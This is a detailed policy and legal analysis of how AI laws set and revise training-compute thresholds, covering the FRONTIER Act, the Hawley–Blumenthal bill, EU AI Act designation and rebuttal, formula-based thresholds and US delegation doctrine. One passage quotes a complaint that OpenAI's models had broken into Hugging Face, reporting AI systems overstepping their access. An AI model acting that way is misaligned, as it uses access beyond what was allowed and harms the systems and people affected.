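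The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a rule that replaces this whole definition, which could mean a new number, a detailed counting rule or a test unrelated to compute. The new definition would take effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, like an ordinary law. The bill doesn't create a faster procedure, so opponents in the Senate could insist on 60 votes. In practice, the Secretary could do little more than write the first draft. California's Department of Technology has a similar role, except that it must report every year, while the Secretary can choose whether to propose a definition.

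The bill also leaves gaps that a new definition could fix. It doesn't list the stages of training that count. It defines "computing power" to include resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models, but measures a system by how much computing power was used to train it. A developer could argue that generating rollouts is running the model rather than training it, and the government could answer that running counts too. Fines of at least $1 million a day would give both sides good reason to go to court over this.

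### A House bill that lets an agency raise the number

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an agency raise the bill's threshold, but not lower it, without asking Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, and the largest would also need independent assessments.

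The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in California and New York, the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and RL. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the number by regulation after public notice and comment. The Under Secretary would have to:

- review the threshold at least every two years and publish the decision with reasons
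- choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest
- take into account more efficient algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on companies
- wait at least 180 days after publishing a final regulation before it takes effect

These instructions don't fit a power that can only raise the threshold, because more efficient algorithms are the main reason to lower one. If the Under Secretary found in 2029 that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the criteria would call for covering them, but the power to "increase" the threshold would not allow it. The Under Secretary could publish the finding, but Congress would have to act to lower the threshold.

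The 180-day delay is also odd, because a waiting period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, and a higher threshold can only remove duties. The delay would mostly keep developers under rules that the government had already decided they didn't need.

Raising the threshold could also limit which models the government can suspend. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the threshold rose to 10^27, the Secretary couldn't use this power against a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, because it would no longer be a frontier model. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, so California and New York might not be able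 to impose such duties on the models excluded by the higher threshold.

The Under Secretary might also have some influence over the counting rule. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning, RL and any "other substantial modification" of an earlier model, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for what counts as one. Those criteria might add techniques the bill doesn't mention. But the bill's definition of a substantial modification covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, and these take almost no training compute. The sponsors seem to have used one term for two purposes.

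The bill also has a cross-reference mistake in the clause that gives an agency the power to raise the threshold. The clause refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions in that section have numbers, not letters. The twelfth definition is the right one and l is the twelfth letter, so a court would probably work out what Congress meant.

In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It does not appear to have moved further by early December.

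### How the federal designs compare

| Mechanism | What officials may change | Duty or option | Starting number | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 1998 | The performance level; the President also changed the unit | Option | 2,000 MTOPS | Receives a report and has 60 days to react |
| Executive Order 14110 | All the technical conditions | Duty to define them and update "as needed" | 10^26 operations | None |
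| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The whole definition, by proposal only | Option | 10^26 operations | Must approve by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act | The threshold, upwards only | Option to raise, duty to review every two years | 10^26 operations | None required |

Each of the AI measures starts with 10^26 and keeps that number unless officials change it. This is sensible, because a law with no number would be useless until an agency finished its work. But it also means the starting number is likely to last, as the interim conditions in Biden's order did, so legislators should probably choose one they would accept for years.

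A duty to review the number is easier to enforce when it has a deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone could check whether the Under Secretary had published a decision within two years. The wording "as needed on a regular basis" set no deadline, so nobody could tell when an update was late. But two years is a long interval, because if frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it would grow 16- to 25-fold between reviews.

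Even where a bill gives Congress no special role, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it overturn an agency's rule by a joint resolution that doesn't need the usual 60 votes in the Senate. The president can veto that resolution, and would have little reason to sign one against his or her own administration's rule. A new number set under the FRONTIER Act therefore stands unless Congress and the president agree to cancel it, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires their agreement before a new number can take effect.

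The wording of a statute that gives an agency power also matters more than it did in 2006. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. An administration that replaced a unit today under a statute that mentions only a "level" would run a greater risk of losing in court. If Congress wants an agency to decide how rollouts or synthetic data count, it would do better to write that into the law.

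A statute, unlike the 2023 order, also protects the mechanism from a change of president. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the export controls on high-performance computers because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. He kept them because the defence act required it, and recommended that his successor ask Congress for a repeal. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

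## Thresholds that move without an amendment, and designation of single models

Every mechanism described so far requires an official or a legislature to set each new number. A law can avoid this by defining its threshold with a formula that raises the number as training runs grow. It can also leave the number unchanged and let a regulator move individual models in or out of the stricter category, as the EU's AI Act does.

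### A tenth of the largest training run

A simple formula ties the threshold to the largest training run that anyone knows about:

threshold for the year = largest known run at the start of the year ÷ 10

In the data behind *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, the largest run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest of 2024, GPT-4o, was smaller, at 3.8 × 10^25. xAI's Grok 4 followed in 2025. Ord attributes 10^26 operations to its post-training. If xAI used as much compute for pre-training, the total was about 2 × 10^26.

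| Year | Largest known run at the start of the year | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | Grok 4, about 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |

The formula would have set a threshold of half the EU's 10^25 in 2025 and twice that number in 2026. If David Sacks is right that the leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations to train, the threshold for 2027 would rise, without anyone having to propose it, to the 10^26 that the study for the Commission's research service recommended.

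EU law already has a threshold of this kind. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by 5% or more, the Commission must adjust the threshold by delegated act to bring it back to a tenth. This works because population figures are public and change slowly, unlike figures for the largest training runs, which are mostly secret and change fast.

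The Commission might be able to write a formula for the threshold into Article 51 by delegated act. Parliament and the Council could then object to the formula, but not to the thresholds it later produced, and a court might ask whether the legislature meant to give up that control.

### Where the formula breaks

The formula depends on how much compute the largest training run used, which the leading labs don't publish. If a company had secretly trained a model with 10^27 operations in 2025, the threshold for 2026 should have been 10^26. A regulator working from public estimates would have set it at 2 × 10^25 and mistakenly imposed duties on every developer between the two. The regulator could demand the figure in confidence, but once it published the threshold, anyone could multiply by ten to learn how much compute the largest run used. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact amount but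 make the threshold less accurate.

A single unusual run can also distort the result. In 2018 one model, ResNet-101, accounted for about 78% of the training compute in the data that Kumar and Manning used. If a company trained a model with 10^28 operations while its closest rivals were at 9 × 10^26, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and all the rivals would lose their duties at once. The outlier need not be a very good model. By Ord's account, Grok 4's enormous RL run did little for its performance, yet it doubled everybody's threshold in the example above. A formula based on the third-largest run, or on the median of the largest run from each of five companies, would be much steadier.

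The threshold can change while a developer is training a model, and how much this affects the developer depends on the wording of the formula. If the formula used only the largest run of the previous year, the threshold would have fallen from 5 × 10^24 in 2024 to 3.8 × 10^24 in 2025. A company halfway through a run of 4.5 × 10^24 operations would have acquired new duties on 1 January 2025. Using the largest run to date avoids this, because the threshold can never fall. But the threshold could still rise, so the developer of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would have had duties in December 2025 and none in January 2026, even though the model was no less capable. The law would have to specify whether duties last for a model's whole life.

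Kumar and Manning describe a version that gives developers a little notice. The regulator sets the threshold based on the largest model at the start of a three-month period and applies it to models trained during that period. Since training usually takes two to six months, the threshold would still change at least once during many runs.

The formula's most serious weakness is that it compares one amount of compute with another. If a new training method let a developer match the leading models with a twentieth of their compute, its model would stay below the threshold. The threshold would also rise as other companies trained larger models, making the problem worse than under a fixed threshold.

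The formula only partly protects against a bad counting rule, so legislators who adopt one still have to decide what to count. If every developer left out the same share of its compute, the largest run and the threshold would shrink by that share too, and the law would cover the same models. But RL's share differs from model to model. Counting only pre-training would reduce Grok 4 to 10^26 operations and the 2026 threshold to 10^25. A model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, nearly all pre-training, would then be above the threshold, whereas it is below if RL counts too.

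### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 of how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They fitted their forecasting model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database was probably incomplete for that year.

The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, including training and inference. One estimate had this total growing 3.4-fold a year, and another, based on past training runs, 6.3-fold. The forecast gives the lower figure three times as much weight, for a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40% of the total will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

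Next, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models in the next tenfold band down. They assumed this pattern would continue, and drew the largest model's share of each year's training compute at random, mostly between 5% and 50%. Their program filled each size band with models until it had used up the band's compute, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

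The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25, all models to date | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10^26, all models to date | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10^27, all models to date | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest run, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |
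| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest run, new models that year | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–17) |

The table exaggerates how much more manageable the relative thresholds are, because its rows for fixed thresholds count every model ever released, while its rows for relative thresholds count only one year's releases. On the median forecasts, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 during 2028, compared with 15 for the relative threshold, which is still a large difference.

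The relative numbers are also steady largely by assumption. If models keep the same spread of sizes below the largest one, and the largest keeps taking a similar share of the total, then the number within a factor of ten has to stay about the same. The real numbers were less steady. From 2020 to 2023, the database has 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest. These all fall within the forecasting method's ranges for those years, but that is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to the same period.

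The number of known models above 10^25 rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to about 30 in April 2025. At that pace it would have reached about 45 by the end of the year, which was the median forecast. For 10^26, Epoch AI later projected around 30 models by the start of 2027, a little above the median forecast of 24 and well inside the range. This projection gives the forecast only modest support, because it is not an actual count and it comes from the organisation whose data Kumar and Manning used.

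The forecast may be too low for the very largest models. Its median estimate is only two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, whereas Sacks describes roughly 10^27 as typical of the leading models. His figure is a round number from a political argument, and Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 is too incomplete, so neither can show whether the forecast is too low.

The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number whose providers have legal duties. The AI Act imposes no duties for a Chinese model that nobody offers in the EU, but a company that heavily modifies someone else's model may acquire duties under the Act.

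### The export rule that followed open models

The United States briefly had a self-adjusting compute threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule didn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

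It also excluded closed models below a number that depended on the best open model. To find the number, one had to ask how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods. Call that N. In effect:

threshold = 10^26 or N, whichever is higher

Suppose the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, but a developer using the best published methods could match it with 3 × 10^26. N would be 3 × 10^26, and a company would not need a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If researchers then published a method that halved the compute needed, N would stay at 3 × 10^26. Under the rule, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could rely on it. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* said the scale could "float upwards".

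The allowance for modified open models would have risen too. A company could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model, or a quarter of N if that was higher, without needing a licence for the result. With N at 3 × 10^26, the allowance would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. That is a good reason to relax an export control but not to relax safety duties, because a dangerous open model doesn't make a similar closed model any safer. Relaxing safety duties this way would also let a foreign company raise the American threshold by publishing a powerful model.

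Basing N on capability is better than basing it on a tenth of the largest run. But the rule then converted capability back into compute using published methods, and BIS acknowledged that closed labs have better methods that they don't publish. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore be more capable than the best open model and still escape the control.

Someone would also have had to work out N, because the rule referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming any. Exporters could classify their own models with the help of official guidance or technical opinions, and ArentFox Schiff suggested that those who found this too difficult could ask BIS for a decision instead.

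None of this was tested in practice. When BIS issued the rule, it knew of no open model above 10^26, so the adjustment had no immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that in May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

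### How the Commission can add a model

The AI Act takes the other approach, which is to designate single models. Under Article 51(1)(b), as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, the Commission can designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the most advanced models. The model's training compute doesn't have to reach 10^25 or any other threshold.

The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can update by delegated act. They cover the model's parameters, data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. Reach includes the number of registered end users, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex sets no weights, so a model can qualify without scoring highly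 on every criterion.

Designation is useful for models that rely on RL. In an answer about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. RL is one of the main ways developers improve these abilities. If a developer argued that its discarded rollouts didn't count and reported 9.8 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could designate the model based on its capabilities, without settling whether the rollouts count. It could do the same with a small model distilled from a large, unreleased teacher.

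The Commission can start the designation process itself or respond to a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission, which doesn't have to agree with the panel, informs the AI Board and can then request documents or evaluate the model before it decides.

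Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert that a model belongs in the category seems a more natural basis for designating it. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can still act on its own initiative in response to the second kind of alert.

Finding the models is a bigger difficulty. The developer of a capable model below 10^25 operations might reasonably think it has nothing to report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. It also quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If regulators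 hear about the best-known developers this way, they may hear about smaller ones even later.

### How a developer can get a model out

Article 52(2) lets a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations contest its classification, but requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, including a large RL run that failed to improve it. The compute from that run still counts, but the company could use test results to show that the model performs like a much smaller one.

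The timing makes this difficult. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and must present its arguments with the notification. A company that plans its training carefully may know months in advance, when it has no finished model to test and has to rely on forecasts. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The word "exceptionally" causes a different problem. Because high-impact capabilities are relative to the leading models, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations has a fairly good argument for an exception if the leading models use 50 times as much. But dozens of developers could soon make the same argument, and the exception would then cover most models near the threshold. Raising the threshold would then make more sense than continuing to grant exceptions.

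Developers of designated models have a separate right under Article 52(5) to ask the Commission to reassess the designation, starting six months after it is made. They must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. For example, a developer might show that newer models are now far more capable than its own. The Commission "may decide" to reassess, so it can also refuse. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

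Only developers of models the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria have this right. Developers whose models entered the category by passing 10^25 operations have no equivalent, even if their only chance to object came before training was complete. So the developer of an old model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations could keep its duties for years, while the developer of a designated model trained with 9 × 10^24 could ask to have it removed from the category after six months. There seems to be no good reason for the difference.

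| Error in the compute test | Correction | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model is below 10^25 | Designation under Article 52(4) | The Commission |
| A model above 10^25 poses no systemic risk | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) | The developer |
| A designated model no longer poses systemic risk | Reassessment under Article 52(5) | The developer |

These corrections don't change the counting rule. If the Commission designated a model whose developer had left out its rollouts, the next developer could leave them out too, and the Commission would need a new decision for that model. Its small evaluation unit can't prepare such decisions often. On the other hand, a designation is a decision about a named model, so the developer can challenge it directly in the EU's General Court. It probably can't challenge the Commission's guidelines that way.

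### No visible use so far

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal under the AI Act. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* concerns the law on online platforms, which classifies services by their number of users, not by training compute.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list should eventually show which models are in the category, but it need not include the reason for each listing, and it would omit any model whose developer had persuaded the Commission that it did not belong. Other developers would learn little from a successful rebuttal unless the Commission chose to publish its reasons.

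Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared in October, when the Commission was focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies train models far above 10^25 operations, whose classification is hardly in doubt, so the incidents gave the Commission no reason to use its power to designate smaller models.

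## Speed of revision against legal certainty

The longer a revision takes, the further the largest training runs move ahead of the threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold a year. Developers plan training runs many months ahead and want to know which duties will apply when a run ends. A quick revision procedure helps keep the law current, but it usually makes that planning harder.

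### How far compute grows during one revision

If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(m ÷ 12) during a revision that takes m months. The table uses the fastest realistic version of each route, based on actual cases where there are any.

| Route | Shortest realistic time | Who can block it | How binding the result is | Growth of compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean presidential decree | 10 weeks | The cabinet or the President | Binding, within the limits of the Act | 1.4 times |
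| European Commission guidelines | 87 days | Nobody outside the Commission | Not binding on courts or developers | 1.5 times |
| New York amendment | 3 months | Either house or the governor | Binding | 1.5 times |
| EU delegated act | 4 months, or 7 with an extension | Parliament or the Council | Binding | 1.7 times, or 2.6 |
| California urgency bill | About 4 months | Just over a third of either house, or the governor | Binding | 1.7 times |
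| Amendment of the EU's AI Act | 8 months | Parliament or the Council | Binding | 3 times |
| Agency rule under the proposed FRONTIER Act | About 9 months | Congress and the President together | Binding, but can only raise the number | 3.3 times |
| Ordinary California bill | 12 months | Either house or the governor | Binding | 5 times |

The FRONTIER Act figure assumes 60 days of public comment and a month to write the final rule, followed by the bill's 180-day wait. A self-adjusting formula needs no procedure, but if it updates once a year, compute still grows fivefold between updates.

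In the EU, the procedure accounts for only a small part of the delay. Bertuzzi reported on 30 July 2025 that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold. At Epoch AI's rate, frontier compute has grown eight- to ninefold since then, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft. In the four months a delegated act takes, compute would have grown by a factor of 1.7. A faster procedure would not have helped much, because the Commission had not decided what it wanted.

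Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also rose quickly, from under a tenth for OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 to about half for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. An ordinary California bill takes longer than those ten months. Guidelines or a delegated act could have been completed in that time if officials had noticed the change early enough.

RL's share will probably change more slowly from now on. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the rapid increases in RL compute depend on a very low starting point and will soon become impractical. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models, but the rise is gradual. If both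 findings hold, the counting rule needs one thorough revision and then occasional corrections, while the threshold goes out of date every year.

### Why developers want a rule they can plan around

Legal certainty means that people can work out what the law requires before they act. The EU's Court of Justice treats it as a general principle of EU law. Rules must be clear and precise, and their effects must be foreseeable, especially when the rules impose burdens.

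AI developers commit money early, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI expects the longest to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that to make no economic sense. If a developer started such a nine-month run on the day the Commission published a draft delegated act, the new threshold could apply with five months of training left.

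The AI Act's notification deadline depends on this planning, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains, and a developer that gets the count wrong may miss the deadline. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million for a company that turns over €10 billion.

Reclassifying a model doesn't stop anyone from selling it. A lab that already has five models above the threshold can add a sixth without much trouble. Reclassification is hardest on a company whose first model unexpectedly crosses the threshold, because it has to set up evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security from scratch.

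Legislatures can also leave companies uncertain about their duties until shortly before a deadline. The Digital Omnibus postponed duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement therefore became binding only six days before the original deadline.

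Having no written rule is even worse for legal certainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Officials can revise such criteria quickly, but developers can't plan for them.

### A notified model when the threshold rises

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and notified the Commission in autumn 2026. The model used about a seventeenth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. Epoch AI now estimates that run at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, well above the total implied by Ord's figures. On 1 February 2027, the Commission adopts a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26 from 1 May.

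Until 1 May the developer keeps all its duties, even if everyone expects the act to pass. After that date the presumption of systemic risk no longer covers the model. But Article 51 doesn't say that the model leaves the category, because the test is high-impact capabilities, not compute. The Commission should therefore state in the delegated act that models below the new threshold leave the category on the effective date unless it designates them. Otherwise a cautious developer would have to wait for the Commission to update its list.

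The developer would still have its ordinary duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. It would presumably still have to report an April incident in May, because the duty to report it arose under the old threshold.

The developer gains from the change, so it does not need the protection that EU law gives to legitimate expectations. If it had neglected its evaluations before 1 May, it might instead invoke Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which an offender benefits when a later law provides a lighter penalty. But in *Clergeau* (2018), the Court of Justice allowed France to convict exporters who had made false declarations to get subsidies for beef, although later rules made such exports eligible. The rule change was a technical adjustment to the market and did not make the false declarations any less serious. A higher compute threshold looks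 similar, so the Commission could probably still fine the developer for its earlier neglect. Otherwise, companies could ignore their duties whenever they expected the threshold to rise.

### A model below the threshold when the count widens

A second developer counts 6.2 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 1.8 × 10^24 of RL updates, for a total of 8 × 10^24. It leaves out the 3 × 10^24 operations that generated its rollouts. The Commission then adopts a counting rule that expressly includes rollouts, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The new total is 37.5% above the reported one, so the 30% margin for estimates doesn't cover the difference.

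The date from which a new count applies depends on whether the Commission has changed the law or only explained it. Guidelines can only explain existing law. If the "cumulative" compute in Article 51 always included rollouts, the model has been above the threshold since its training, because the Court's interpretation of a provision normally applies from the day the provision took effect. A delegated act would change the law only from its own effective date, assuming the Commission has the power to redefine the count, which is doubtful.

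Either way, the developer has duties from now on. New EU rules normally apply at once to the future effects of existing situations, such as selling an already trained model next month. Lawyers don't call this retroactive, even though the developer chose the model's size under the old rule and can't undo the training.

To rely on a legitimate expectation, the developer would need precise and unconditional assurances from the authority. The guidelines give no such assurances about rollouts, and they state that their exclusions may change. The developer would be in a much better position with a written answer from the AI Office that it need not count its rollouts.

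In 1988 the Commission suspended imports of Chilean apples while a cargo belonging to the company Sofrimport was already at sea. In *Sofrimport v Commission* (1990), the Court annulled the suspension for goods in transit. A developer whose training run is unfinished when the counting rules change is in much the same position as Sofrimport. But Sofrimport won because an EU regulation expressly required the Commission to take account of goods in transit, and the AI Act has no equivalent for training runs. The Act's transitional rule gave developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply, but it does not cover later revisions.

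The developer is best protected against penalties. Article 49 of the Charter forbids punishment for conduct that was lawful at the time. In *Regina v Kirk* (1984), the Court held that a retroactive fishing regulation could not justify a British fine on a Danish skipper for something he did before the regulation was adopted. The Court has applied the same principle to competition fines, which resemble those in the AI Act. If a delegated act adds rollouts to the compute count, the Commission therefore can't fine the developer for failing to notify earlier.

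New guidelines leave the developer in a weaker position, because officially the law hasn't changed. The developer could still argue that it was not negligent and that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, as the Court held in *Könecke* (1984). That defence is decent if the developer wrote down its reasons for leaving out rollouts, and poor if its engineers had told management that rollouts should count.

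The developer also can't carry out some duties late, such as notifying the Commission during a run that ended last year. A sensible transitional rule would keep the two-week notification deadline, starting when the new count applies, and allow a few months for the first full evaluation.

### How much American legislatures can delegate

Congress may let an agency write rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The Court kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a telecoms subsidy fund financed by charges that an agency sets, although the paper had noted expectations that the Court would tighten it. A statute requiring an agency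 to keep a compute threshold level with the most advanced models would very likely meet the test.

The major questions doctrine is a bigger risk. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that defining frontier AI could plausibly count as such a matter in some regulatory contexts. Congress can address this risk by explicitly giving the agency that power in the statute.

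*Loper Bright* (2024) affects smaller questions, including most disputes about counting. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains the change with a case about motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so under the law at the time the department won. Today the court would choose the better reading itself, and give the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

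The meaning of "reinforcement learning" (RL) in the FRONTIER Act could end up in court, as the meaning of "small electric motor" did. The bill doesn't give the Under Secretary of Commerce express power to decide whether RL compute includes rollouts or grading. If the Under Secretary issued a rule on that point, a developer could ask a court to interpret the term for itself. A rule that included rollouts might survive, since that is the better reading, but its validity would be uncertain until the case ended.

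How much discretion agencies keep is unsettled. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, list open questions about how judges should exercise "independent judgment" and how much weight an agency's view deserves. Under an argument set out in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?*, courts would settle questions they can answer from the text alone, and agencies would draw the lines needed to apply a vague term to particular situations. On that approach, a court would probably decide whether rollouts are part of RL, and the agency would decide how to estimate them.

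Congress could avoid most of this by separately listing the powers to change the number, the operations that count and the method of estimation. An agency that could change only the number would not be able to respond to a breakthrough that makes compute less relevant. Agencies can't make their rules retroactive unless Congress expressly allows it, as the Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). A federal rule that widened the count would therefore normally apply only from its effective date.

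California's courts apply their own delegation doctrine, under which the Legislature must settle the fundamental policy and give adequate direction, and can then leave the rest to an agency. In the leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), voters in the city of Alhambra wanted to pay firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid. The California Supreme Court held that this formula, which tied pay to decisions made elsewhere, was not an unlawful delegation. A threshold tied to the largest training run raises a similar issue and would probably survive a challenge.

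*Loper Bright* doesn't govern how California courts read California statutes, though their approach differs little from it. Since *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), those courts have reviewed rules an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power lightly, and have weighed an agency's interpretation of a statute case by case. The early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General delegated lawmaking power, which would very likely have been constitutional.

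### Should an agency or the legislature decide?

Those who favour revision by agencies point out that every fixed threshold goes wrong. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect a law that is not updated to stop covering its intended targets "by default". An agency can hire engineers, collect confidential figures and correct a mistake without reopening the whole statute.

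Reviews at fixed intervals make it more likely that the agency will use its power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, in which every agency said that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval. For emergencies, the paper suggests that Congress authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them.

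Critics worry that an agency will extend a law about catastrophic risks to ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo would address this with a purpose clause, for example one that limits updates to "the most advanced models to date" in at least one domain or to models that substantially increase a named risk. Such a clause is a good safeguard against overreach, but it does not help if an agency reviews the threshold badly or not at all. The history of American export controls and of Article 51(3) suggests that poor or absent review is at least as likely as overreach.

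The argument for leaving changes to the legislature is that deciding which companies these laws cover is their central political choice. Moving a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 can free a company from most of its duties, and elected members should have to vote for that. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that a statutory definition is harder to challenge in court. A bill also gives months of public warning. Legislatures aren't always slow, either. New York replaced its whole definition in about three months.

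But legislatures act quickly when they have another reason to, as New York did to match California and the EU did to postpone deadlines, though the EU left the compute threshold unchanged. Copying a definition from another state's law also makes it harder to revise. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, so three legislatures would now have to amend their laws to keep them aligned.

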